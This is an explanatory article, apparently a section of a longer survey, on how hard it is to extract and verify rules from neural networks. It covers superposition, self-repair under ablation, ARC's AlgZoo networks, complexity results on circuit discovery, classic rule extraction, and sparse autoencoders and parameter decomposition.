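One possible cause of polysemantic units is the choice of coordinates. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two features that each have their own unit until a 45-degree rotation makes both units respond to both features. Replacing a and b with u and v does the same, apart from a change of scale and a flipped axis. The two features still lie along perpendicular directions, and rotating back separates them completely.

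A unit can also come to respond to two features by chance. Its random starting weights may make it respond slightly to both, and training can strengthen both responses even if the layer has enough units for every feature to have its own. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues showed this in small models. Noise during training can have a similar effect by making it useful to store a feature in several units, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025).

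In these cases, there is enough room to give every feature a direction of its own. Sometimes there isn't.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, so that features overlap. Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features, whose values f1, f2 and f3 are zero or positive. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. The three features can instead have directions at 120 degrees to each other:

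w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (−0.5, 0.87), w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer's activations are f1·w1 + f2·w2 + f3·w3. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies the activations entry by entry with that feature's direction and adds the results. A direction gives 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so the reading for the first feature is

f1 − 0.5·f2 − 0.5·f3.

The last two terms are interference. A ReLU can remove some of it:

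| Feature values | Activations | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so two units store three features without error. If two are active, the readings are too low, and a weak feature can be read as zero. If all three are equally active, the units' activations are the same as when none is active, so no method of reading them could distinguish the two cases.

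The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features are sparse, meaning each is usually zero. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do.

No other arrangement of three directions in two dimensions has a smaller total squared overlap. For d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps, counted in both orders, add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Here that bound is 3 × (3 − 2)/2 = 1.5, and the six overlaps of −0.5 meet it, since 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Larger layers have much more room because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small networks trained to store sparse features learn such arrangements, including triangles and pentagons.

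Superposition makes weights harder to read because every unit is polysemantic (the first unit in the example holds f1 − 0.5·f2 − 0.5·f3) and because a weight that reads one feature also picks up the others. Suppose f2 is the context cue. In the second row of the table, the cue has a value of 0.4, but its reading is zero because f1 is also active. A network like this could follow a contextual rule almost always and miss the cue only on certain rare combinations of features, and nothing in its weights would look like an exception.

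Overlap can also make a probe's results misleading. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in one number, f1 − f2, where each feature is either 0 or 1. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but the best linear probe never explains more than half of a feature's variation.

How much of this happens in a given network has to be measured. Bereska and colleagues estimate how many units a layer would need to store its features without interference, then divide that by the number it has. In small networks for algorithmic tasks, the ratio was no higher than 1, probably because the inputs to such tasks aren't sparse. The inputs to the a/b/c task aren't sparse either, since a and b are rarely zero.

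Storing features in superposition is also easier to demonstrate than computing with them. A toy model with 50 units seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the model's design had accidentally mixed other inputs into the target answers. When they removed the mixing, the model did no better on sparse inputs than one that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest.

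### Counting the pieces

A ReLU network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant as long as the same units stay active. You can therefore describe it completely by listing the input range and formula of each of these linear pieces. Within the task's range, the four-unit network has four pieces, one for each unit. Two have the formula a and two have the formula b.

In deeper networks, the list can grow exponentially. Consider a layer with two units that computes

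T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, which makes two straight pieces. Feeding the result into a second copy of the layer gives a line that rises and falls twice, with four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21 from one input. Thirty copies produce more than a billion.

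Trained networks may have far fewer pieces than the maximum, and many of those pieces may have similar formulas. But a rule such as "report a in context 0" is short because it groups pieces together, and the weights don't include labels for which pieces to group.

### Backup parts

Since weights are hard to interpret directly, researchers often ablate a part of the network and see what changes. This can fail when another part takes over. To see how, add a unit to a later layer of the original four-unit network:

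h5 = ReLU(a − 2c − h1)

We can add h5 to the output with a weight of 1. Because h1 = ReLU(a − 2c), the input to h5 is never positive while h1 works, so h5 stays at zero. Ablating h1 by setting it to zero makes h5 equal ReLU(a − 2c), the value h1 would have had. The output doesn't change, which suggests that h1 does nothing. Ablating h5 alone has no effect either. Only ablating both changes the output, which falls from 0.8 to 0 when a = 0.8 in context 0.

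Researchers call this self-repair, and it occurs in trained language models. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to copy the right name in the two-name task described earlier, and other heads took over much of the copying. Ablation can therefore show that a network is able to do without a part that it normally uses.

### AlgZoo

*AlgZoo* tests whether these obstacles are manageable in networks with only a few hundred weights. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, published this collection of networks in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple algorithmic tasks.

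The researchers spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position. This depends on context too, because whether 0.3 is the right choice depends on all the other numbers. The networks are recurrent and read one number at a time. Their activations start at zero and change with each new number x_t as follows:

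h_{t+1} = ReLU(W_hh·h_t + W_hi·x_t)

W_hi contains the weights from the input to the units, and W_hh the weights from the units to each other. After the last number, a third set of weights, W_oh, turns the activations into a score for each position, and the highest score is the answer. A network with d units for sequences of length n has d + d² + nd weights. The researchers analysed three of them, using random numbers from a bell curve as inputs:

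| Units | Sequence length | Weights | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No |

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. The researchers built a perfect network for this case by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1. Its two units end with the values ReLU(x_1 − x_0) and ReLU(x_0 − x_1), where x_0 is the first number and x_1 the second. The first position's score is x_1 − x_0 and the second's is x_0 − x_1, so the position of the smaller number always gets the higher score.

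The trained network's weights have the same signs but less tidy values. The researchers explained the network by going through its six linear pieces. In four of them, comparing two coefficients shows that the answer is always right. In the other two, the answer is always right only if the coefficients of x_0 and x_1 are equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. This mismatch produces wrong answers in a thin wedge of inputs. The wedge's size implies about one error in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

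Even the network with 32 weights had too many pieces for the researchers to consider this method adequate. They used approximate symmetries in the weights to group similar cases, and learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

### What the researchers found in 432 weights

In the largest of the three networks, they looked for groups of units that receive little input from the rest. Units 2 and 4 form such a group. After rescaling, and with weights rounded to whole numbers, they change as follows when a new number x arrives:

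- new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)
- new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Together, they keep track of the largest number so far. If unit 2 and unit 4 add up to the previous maximum, unit 2 takes over that maximum and unit 4 records by how much x exceeds it, if at all. Their new sum is then the new maximum:

| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
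| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The sum starts at 0, so it stays there if all the numbers are negative.

Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the newest number is below the maximum. Units 6 and 1 do something similar, but unit 6 leaves the second-newest number out of the maximum and unit 1 leaves out the third-newest. Such maximums are useful because leaving out the largest number gives the second-largest, while leaving out any other number changes nothing. The researchers hand-built a network that computes all ten of these maximums and is right 99% of the time.

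The handmade network has 22 units and the trained one has 16, most of which have no known counterpart in the handmade version. Most of the 11 units outside the group connect strongly to many others, so looking for isolated groups doesn't work there. The weights in the group are only roughly whole numbers, and the researchers did not work out how the small errors add up over ten steps. They understood some of the parts but could not derive the 95.3% from the weights.

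Dense connections and the number of possible on/off patterns over ten steps are enough to make this network hard to read. Superposition may not be the main obstacle. Nobody seems to have measured it in this network, but the network's inputs are almost never zero, and Bereska and colleagues found little superposition in such conditions.

### What counts as an explanation

The Alignment Research Center defines explaining a network as estimating its accuracy mechanistically, by deduction from its structure. The usual alternative is sampling, or running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. A mechanistic estimate may also use a few runs, but it can't be based on the assumption that the network behaves the same way on untested inputs.

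An explanation fails if its estimate is less accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation. For the network with 432 weights, 1,000 runs take about 2.9 million multiplications and typically give the accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points.

One way to cheat is to include the answer in the explanation. To prevent this, AlgZoo suggests adding random noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* has a more general solution, which gives the network a second input called the context. The estimates must be accurate on average over randomly chosen contexts, so memorising a single number is not enough.

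A stricter standard, surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit, because either result was equally likely. For the network with 10 weights, the total was about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of weights, 4 for comparing coefficients, and 22 for the two near-equalities. The researchers count a network as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied. They consider that plausible for this network. Listing every piece of a deep network would fail this standard, because the checks would add up to more bits than the weights contain.

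### Is the standard too strict?

Many uses of an explanation don't require this much. Someone who wants to know whether a network relies on a background cue can change the cue's representation and see whether the output changes. Similarly, the account of units 2 and 4 lets us predict how they will respond to a new number. We therefore know something about the network even if nobody can calculate its error rate, which is easy to estimate by sampling.

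The case for a strict standard is that partial explanations can leave out the cases that matter. We can't tell from the five units the researchers decoded which sequences make up the 4.7% of errors. Sampling also helps little with very rare failures. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply them.

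The standard is more lenient than ordinary interpretability research in one respect. According to the Alignment Research Center, an explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. A network could therefore pass without anyone being able to state its rule. The standard measures whether an explanation is complete, so a network can also fail when people understand part of how it works. The known explanation of the network with 432 weights is clearly incomplete.

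The implications for large models are less clear. The researchers argue that language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding these networks. That seems right for complete explanations. But a larger network might have room for a tidier solution to the same task, as the handmade version with 22 units does, so not every part of a model will necessarily get steadily harder to understand as models grow.

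### Later attempts

After the release, readers tried to explain the 432-weight network. One reader described four of its units with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far. The formula accounted for 99% of the variation in their activity, or about 95% in some cases, but its coefficients changed with the time since the largest number appeared. Most of the other units remained unexamined.

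Martin Keane found that the network was always right when all inputs except the two largest were set to zero, which suggests that its errors come from the smaller numbers. In his account, the activations follow a spiral over time, and the output weights convert the angle along the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter of the size indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

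Keane then worked out which units are active at each step after a large number arrives. With the active units fixed, the remaining steps combine into a single linear formula. But the formula is different for each ordered pair of positions, and ten positions give 90 such pairs, so the result is closer to a list of cases than to a rule. It also relies on patterns that Keane observed by running the network. To meet the standard, he would have to derive those patterns from the weights and calculate the accuracy from them.

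By November 2026, the Alignment Research Center had posted no follow-up on AlgZoo. In June, one of its researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the organisation still did not fully understand any non-trivial example of learned structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, are easier to analyze. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of such networks without running them. Their method calculates statistics of each layer's activations, such as averages and correlations, from those of the layer before. They tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, which have about 328,000 weights, none meaningful by itself. The method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of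 computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

A mechanistic estimate may therefore be possible even when the weights are unreadable. In a random network, a few statistics describe each layer well, but training adds structure that they may miss. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) calls random networks part of the "base case" and expects moving to trained networks to be much harder. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the plan as a bet that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, and puts the odds at "less than 50-50".

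## Are there limits in principle on extracting and checking rules?

Nobody has fully explained AlgZoo's 432-weight network, but a better method might still succeed. Complexity theorists study the more general question of whether any method could work quickly on every network.

Worst-case complexity describes how the time a method needs on its hardest inputs grows with input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast way to decide whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. It is co-NP-hard if a fast method would give a fast way to confirm that no assignment makes the formula true.

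A formula with 50 true/false variables has about 10¹⁵ possible assignments. Under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method can quickly tell for every formula whether some assignment makes it true, so no method is fast on every case of an NP-hard or co-NP-hard problem.

### Checking a proposed rule

One possible rule for the a/b/c network is that if c = 0 and a is at least 0.5, the output is at least 0.5. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied rules of this kind, which have a condition on the input and a conclusion about the output. Deciding whether such a rule holds for every input to a ReLU network is co-NP-complete, which means the problem is co-NP-hard but an exception is easy to confirm once found.

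The proof turns a formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", which must all be true. Each input to the network lies between 0 and 1 and represents one variable. For each clause, the network computes a number that is 1 if the clause is true. It then adds these numbers and subtracts one less than the number of clauses. The output reaches 1 for any choice of true and false that satisfies every clause, and it is 0 everywhere if no such choice exists. The rule "the output is always below 1" therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution.

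Checking a rule is difficult because a single exception may be anywhere in the input space. If only one assignment of values to 50 variables satisfies the formula, the output is zero outside a region that fills at most one part in 10¹⁵ of that space. Random tests would almost certainly miss the region, and because every miss gives zero, the results wouldn't help in deciding where to look next.

Wurm proved that checking whether a set of rules is consistent or exhaustive is co-NP-hard. A set is consistent if some network could obey all its rules, and exhaustive if it leaves at most one possible output for each input. For example, "never give refunds after 30 days" contradicts a rule granting refunds only if a customer can meet that rule's conditions after 30 days. If the conditions are complicated, checking this can amount to solving a logical formula.

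Rules of this form also can't describe much exactly. Wurm proved that if a finite set of them is consistent and exhaustive, the network can only compute a constant. Forty rules, such as "if c = 0 and a is between 0.5 and 0.6, the output is between 0.5 and 0.6", describe the a/b/c task to within 0.1. But a network could output 0.57 for a = 0.52 and still obey them, and narrower intervals would reduce the possible error without eliminating it. The limit comes from the form of the rules, which doesn't allow a conclusion to mention an input. A rule that did so, such as "if c = 0, the output equals a", would be exact.

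### Finding a small circuit

Researchers often look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour before they try to state the rule. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard this search is. They call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all other units are removed. The whole network qualifies, so the aim is to find a small circuit.

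For a single input, deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete. If the circuit has to work for all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is harder because it involves both finding a set of units and ruling out every possible exception. Even a method that solved every NP problem instantly would probably not make this version fast to solve. The difficulty remains if the network is shallow, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

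Some related problems are easier. Given one list of inputs with c = 0 and another with c = 1, a researcher can easily find the units that respond strongly to everything in one list and nothing in the other. Testing for backup parts is co-NP-complete in general, but it is feasible for one input if only a few units are suspected. Ten units have 1,024 subsets, and a researcher can ablate each subset in turn.

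It is also easy to find a circuit with at least one unit whose removal breaks it. A researcher can remove units in a fixed order and search for the point where the output changes, halving the range each time. For a million units, this takes about 20 tests, but the resulting circuit may contain many units it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues argue that common automated methods, which remove one part at a time, are better suited to this easier problem. That would explain why the circuits these methods find are often larger than necessary and fail on inputs outside the test set.

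### Explaining single answers

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model. A decision diagram, which generalizes a decision tree, reaches its answer through a series of yes/no tests. A perceptron is a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. The table shows how hard it is to answer four questions about each kind of model.

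| Question | Decision diagram | Perceptron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to alter the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these inputs determine the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | co-NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that does so? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many combinations of the others give "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

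#P-complete problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones, and are probably harder than anything else in the table. Approximation does not always help with such questions. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, review results on explanations that show how an input could change to get a different answer. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, such explanations are hard even to approximate.

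A model can be readable and still be hard to analyse. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) studies nine questions, some of them similar to those in the table. All nine have fast methods for decision trees, but none do for neural networks or decision lists. A decision list is a series of if-then rules in which the first one that applies gives the answer, much like a shop's written refund policy. Extracting such a list from a network would therefore not make these questions easy to answer.

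Much of the difficulty comes from interactions between inputs. In a model without interactions, which gives each input its own small network and adds up the results, the number of checks needed to find the smallest explanation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, say the model's score is 5 points above the threshold, and changing each of four inputs could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 6 points. The first two inputs can vary freely, since together they lower the score by at most 3. Letting the third vary as well could lower it by 6, past the threshold, so the smallest explanation consists of the last two inputs.

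Such a model can't follow a contextual rule, as the a/b/c task showed. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) examined models that add up parts with several inputs each. Finding the smallest explanation for these models is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as it is for neural networks in general, even when the number of inputs per part has a fixed limit. The proof doesn't show that this holds for a limit of two, which is enough for the a/b/c task.

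The problem arises when parts share inputs. Suppose one part contributes −2 if an input is 0 and 3 if it is 1, while another contributes 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the input doesn't matter. But adding each part's separate worst case gives −4, which wrongly suggests that the input matters. Refaeli and colleagues propose a faster method that accepts such cautious estimates. The inputs in its explanations are always enough to determine the answer, but some may be unnecessary. An exact method is also feasible if the parts overlap little.

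### Rules longer than the network

Even when someone can extract a rule, it may be far longer than the network. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies simplified transformers in which each attention head reads from exactly one token. Every such transformer has an equivalent formula in temporal logic, which can express statements such as "every b comes directly after an a". For some tasks, the shortest equivalent formula is exponentially larger than the transformer. An equivalent finite automaton, which lists every possible state and what follows it, can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer.

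The proof uses transformers that count up to 2^(2^N), although their size grows only as a power of N. For N = 5, the count exceeds 4 billion. Deciding whether such a transformer answers "yes" to any input can take doubly exponential time. These cases depend on inputs much longer than any real prompt, so they don't show that the rules of current language models are this long.

### Many circuits for one rule

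Even with unlimited computing time, there may be no single right explanation to find. XOR ("exclusive or") of two inputs, a and c, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is the smallest contextual rule, since the output is a if c = 0 and the opposite of a if c = 1.

A network can compute XOR by comparing the inputs or by counting how many are 1. The following network does both, with two units for each method:

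- Comparing: 0.5·ReLU(a − c) + 0.5·ReLU(c − a)
- Counting: 0.5·ReLU(a + c) − ReLU(a + c − 1)

It adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.25.

| a | c | Comparing | Counting | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each pair of units gives all four right answers on its own, so the network has two equally small circuits for the same rule. Their outputs differ only on inputs outside the task. In the last row, the comparing units alone would give 0, but the whole network gives 1.

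The comparing units can also be interpreted in more than one way. The context could be c, which determines whether the network reports a or its opposite, or it could equally be a, which determines whether the network reports c or its opposite. Both interpretations predict the same activation in every unit for every input, so no interchange intervention can distinguish them.

This problem, called non-identifiability, affects trained networks as well as those built by hand. Small networks trained on simple logic such as XOR admit many circuits and many interpretations that all pass the usual tests. Larger contextual rules can be ambiguous in the same way, although the context variable itself may be clearer, as in the a/b/c task, where only c switches between the other two inputs.

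Any of the explanations is enough for predicting answers to familiar inputs. But removing a rule by ablation requires finding every circuit that can carry it out, and predicting behaviour on unfamiliar inputs requires knowing which of them the network relies on there.

### Are trained networks easier?

The hardness results concern the worst case, and trained networks may be easier to analyze. The network in Wurm's proof encodes a difficult formula, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network. NP-complete problems can also often be solved in practice. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the search for a small circuit for one input can be translated into a logical formula, so researchers could use existing programs that solve many such formulas well.

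Trained networks might have a structure that makes good circuits easy to find in general. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often produce conflicting or unfaithful circuits, though this could be a weakness of the methods rather than the networks.

Another response is to consider only realistic inputs, since most of the input space is noise. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, found that this can make the problem harder. Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of 0 from images of 1. A fast algorithm can find a set of pixels that determines the tree's answer and from which no pixel can be dropped. But ignoring unrealistic images requires a second model to recognise them, and if that model is a neural network, finding such a set becomes NP-hard.

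Worst cases can also be deliberate: under standard assumptions, cryptographic constructions can hide a rule with a rare condition from any efficient inspection.

### Circuits with guarantees

For small networks, researchers can now find circuits and prove how closely they match the full network within a limited range of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, start with a whole network and try to remove one part at a time. They connect the network and the circuit that would remain to the same input, and remove the part only if a verification program proves that the two outputs differ by no more than a set limit for every input close to a few given images.

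They compared these certified circuits with ordinary ones, which they had checked only on the given images. The circuits' parts are single units in the digit network and filters in the other networks. A filter is a group of units that detect the same pattern across an image.

| Network's task | Parts | Ordinary circuit, average size | Ordinary circuits within the limit for all nearby inputs | Certified circuit, average size | Average time to certify |
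|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects and animals | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

All the certified circuits stayed within the limit. They were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, which took less than a second to find. So the ordinary circuits usually lacked only a few parts, but tiny changes to an image were enough to reveal that those parts were missing.

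A certified circuit may be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that combines x₂ and two copies of x₁ by XOR. The copies cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any one signal breaks the circuit, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. A method that tries only single removals would therefore stop too early. The researchers describe conditions that prevent this and a slower method that can sometimes find the smallest circuit.

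*Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees instead that the circuit stays the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. Neither guarantee covers what the circuit computes, so someone still has to work out the rule.

The guarantees of Hadad and colleagues also become less useful as they cover more inputs, because the certified circuits grow to include almost the whole network. The circuits contained about 16 of the 31 units on average when each pixel of a digit could change by up to 0.01, and about 29 when each could change by up to 0.05. Switching the context is often a much larger change. In the a/b/c task, c moves from 0 to 1, so a guarantee for inputs within 0.05 of one example would never include both contexts. Researchers could add examples from the other context, but the guarantee would still cover only inputs close to those examples.

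## What do extraction methods recover today?

Even a certified circuit doesn't include a statement of the rule it implements. Researchers have extracted rules from networks since 1988, and the early methods produced readable rules for small networks.

### Rules from small networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers, many of them from the 1990s. Some of the methods convert a network's weights into rules unit by unit. Others fit rules to the network's outputs without examining its internals.

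In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed a method that derives M-of-N rules from a network's weights. These rules state that a unit is on if at least M of N conditions hold. Suppose a unit has four yes/no inputs with weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.1, and turns on when the weights of its "yes" inputs add up to more than 3. Any two of the first three inputs are enough to turn it on, but one is not, and the fourth never affects the result. The extracted rule is that the unit is on if at least 2 of the first 3 inputs are "yes".

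If a, b and c are yes/no inputs, three such rules describe the contextual task:

- x is on if "a" and "not c" both hold (2 of 2)
- y is on if "b" and "c" both hold (2 of 2)
- the output is on if x or y is on (1 of 2)

A single M-of-N rule can't do this, because it only counts conditions, and a count is a sum of separate effects.

Craven and Shavlik's 1996 program worked from the network's outputs instead. It generated new inputs, recorded the network's output for each and grew a decision tree that gave the same outputs. For the a/b/c task, the tree would test c first, then a on one branch and b on the other. The tree is easy to read, but it describes only the outputs. A network that selects one of two inputs would yield the same tree as a network that starts with a and adds b − a when the output should be b. The tree would also lack any rare condition that the generated inputs missed.

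Extraction methods for recurrent networks usually tried to recover a finite automaton, a list of internal states with a rule for how each new symbol changes the state. The state can serve as the context variable, so an automaton with two states can treat the same word differently inside and outside quotation marks. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, today's search for circuits in language models resembles this work on automata, which goes back to at least 1992. In 2018, Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav extracted automata by proposing one, comparing it with the network and resolving each disagreement. Their method revealed short strings that some networks misclassified despite perfect test scores.

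These rules became unreadable as networks grew. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, searched for M-of-N rules that describe individual units in image networks. One unit was in the first hidden layer of a network that sorts pictures of clothing, and it received a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Each condition says whether a pixel is above or below some brightness. Depending on how heavily they penalised complexity, they got one of three rules:

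| Rule | Combinations of conditions that turn the unit on | Disagreement with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 1,287 | 0.025% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 4 | 0.043% |
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.13% |

A rule such as "at least 3 of these 4 pixel conditions" describes one unit well, but the rule for a unit in the next layer can be far longer when written out in pixels. If that unit needs 5 of 13 earlier units, and each of those has its own 5-of-13 rule, its pixel rule could have 1,287⁶ combinations, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁸, because there are 1,287 ways to choose 5 of 13.

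Odense and d'Avila Garcez often found no rule for the internal layers that was both short and accurate. The final layer was much easier to describe, and rules using as few as 3 of its 128 inputs often matched it more than 99% of the time. Those inputs are hidden units, though, so a reader would still need to know what each one responds to.

### Features and attribution graphs

Most work on language models has started with that last problem, finding out what the activations represent. Single units don't reveal this under superposition, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the features' directions. It converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then approximates the activations from that list. Training penalises both errors in the approximation and large values in the list. Each number in the list is a candidate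 feature.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The autoencoders explained only about 65% of the variation in the activations, and 65% of the largest autoencoder's features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The researchers also wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features match the model's computation.

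A transcoder helps show how the network gets from one feature to another, which a list of features alone does not show. It imitates a step of the computation by predicting a block of units' output from the block's input, again through a long list of mostly inactive features. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt, which shows how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

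An attribution graph can omit the context that a rule depends on. A common method scores each link by multiplying the value at its start by the effect of a small change in that value. In the four-unit network with a = 0.8, b = −0.3 and c = 0, the link from a to h1 = ReLU(a − 2c) scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, while the link from c scores 0 × (−2) = 0. The other units are off, so the whole graph is a → h1 → output, without the context. When c = 1, the graph runs from b and c through h4, without a. Each graph is correct for its input, but neither contains the rule that c chooses between a and b. A language model might mark c = 0 with a separate active feature, which would then appear in the graph, but the graph would still not show what happens when that feature is inactive.

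Extraction methods can also find structure that isn't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. They point out that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A feature with a sensible description is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the network has learned something. At a minimum, a researcher should check that the same procedure finds less in an untrained network.

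### Splitting the weights into parts

A transcoder approximates a layer with a function of a different form, so it doesn't show which of the layer's weights perform the computation. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights themselves. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition, the first version to cover a whole language model.

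The basic pieces are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix computes a single weighted sum of its inputs, then adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to its outputs. The rewritten four-unit network, whose inputs are u = a + b and v = a − b, shows why such pieces are useful. Its twelve input weights look uninformative, since every weight on u or v is 0.5 or −0.5. But they are the sum of four rank-one parts:

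| Part | Weighted sum it computes | What it adds to h1, h2, h3 and h4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5u + 0.5v, which equals a | a, −a, 0, 0 |
| B | 0.5u − 0.5v, which equals b | 0, 0, b, −b |
| C1 | c | −2c, −2c, 0, 0 |
| C2 | c | 0, 0, 2c, 2c |

The constants stay at 0 for h1 and h2 and at −2 for h3 and h4. In context 0, part A alone gives the right answer. B has no effect because the constants keep h3 and h4 off, and C1 and C2 contribute zero.

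In context 1, it is less obvious which parts the network needs. The next table shows the results of keeping different parts and removing the rest, for a = 0.8, b = −0.3 and c = 1.

| Parts kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B, C1, C2 (the whole network) | −0.3 |
| B, C2 | −0.3 |
| A, B, C2 | 0.5 |
| B, C1, C2 | −0.3 |

C1 suppresses a, which matters only when A is present. With both A and C1 removed, B and C2 still give the right answer, so A and C1 look irrelevant. If A is put back without C1, a appears in the output. An explanation that mentions only B and C2 therefore leaves out the suppression, which is half of what the context does.

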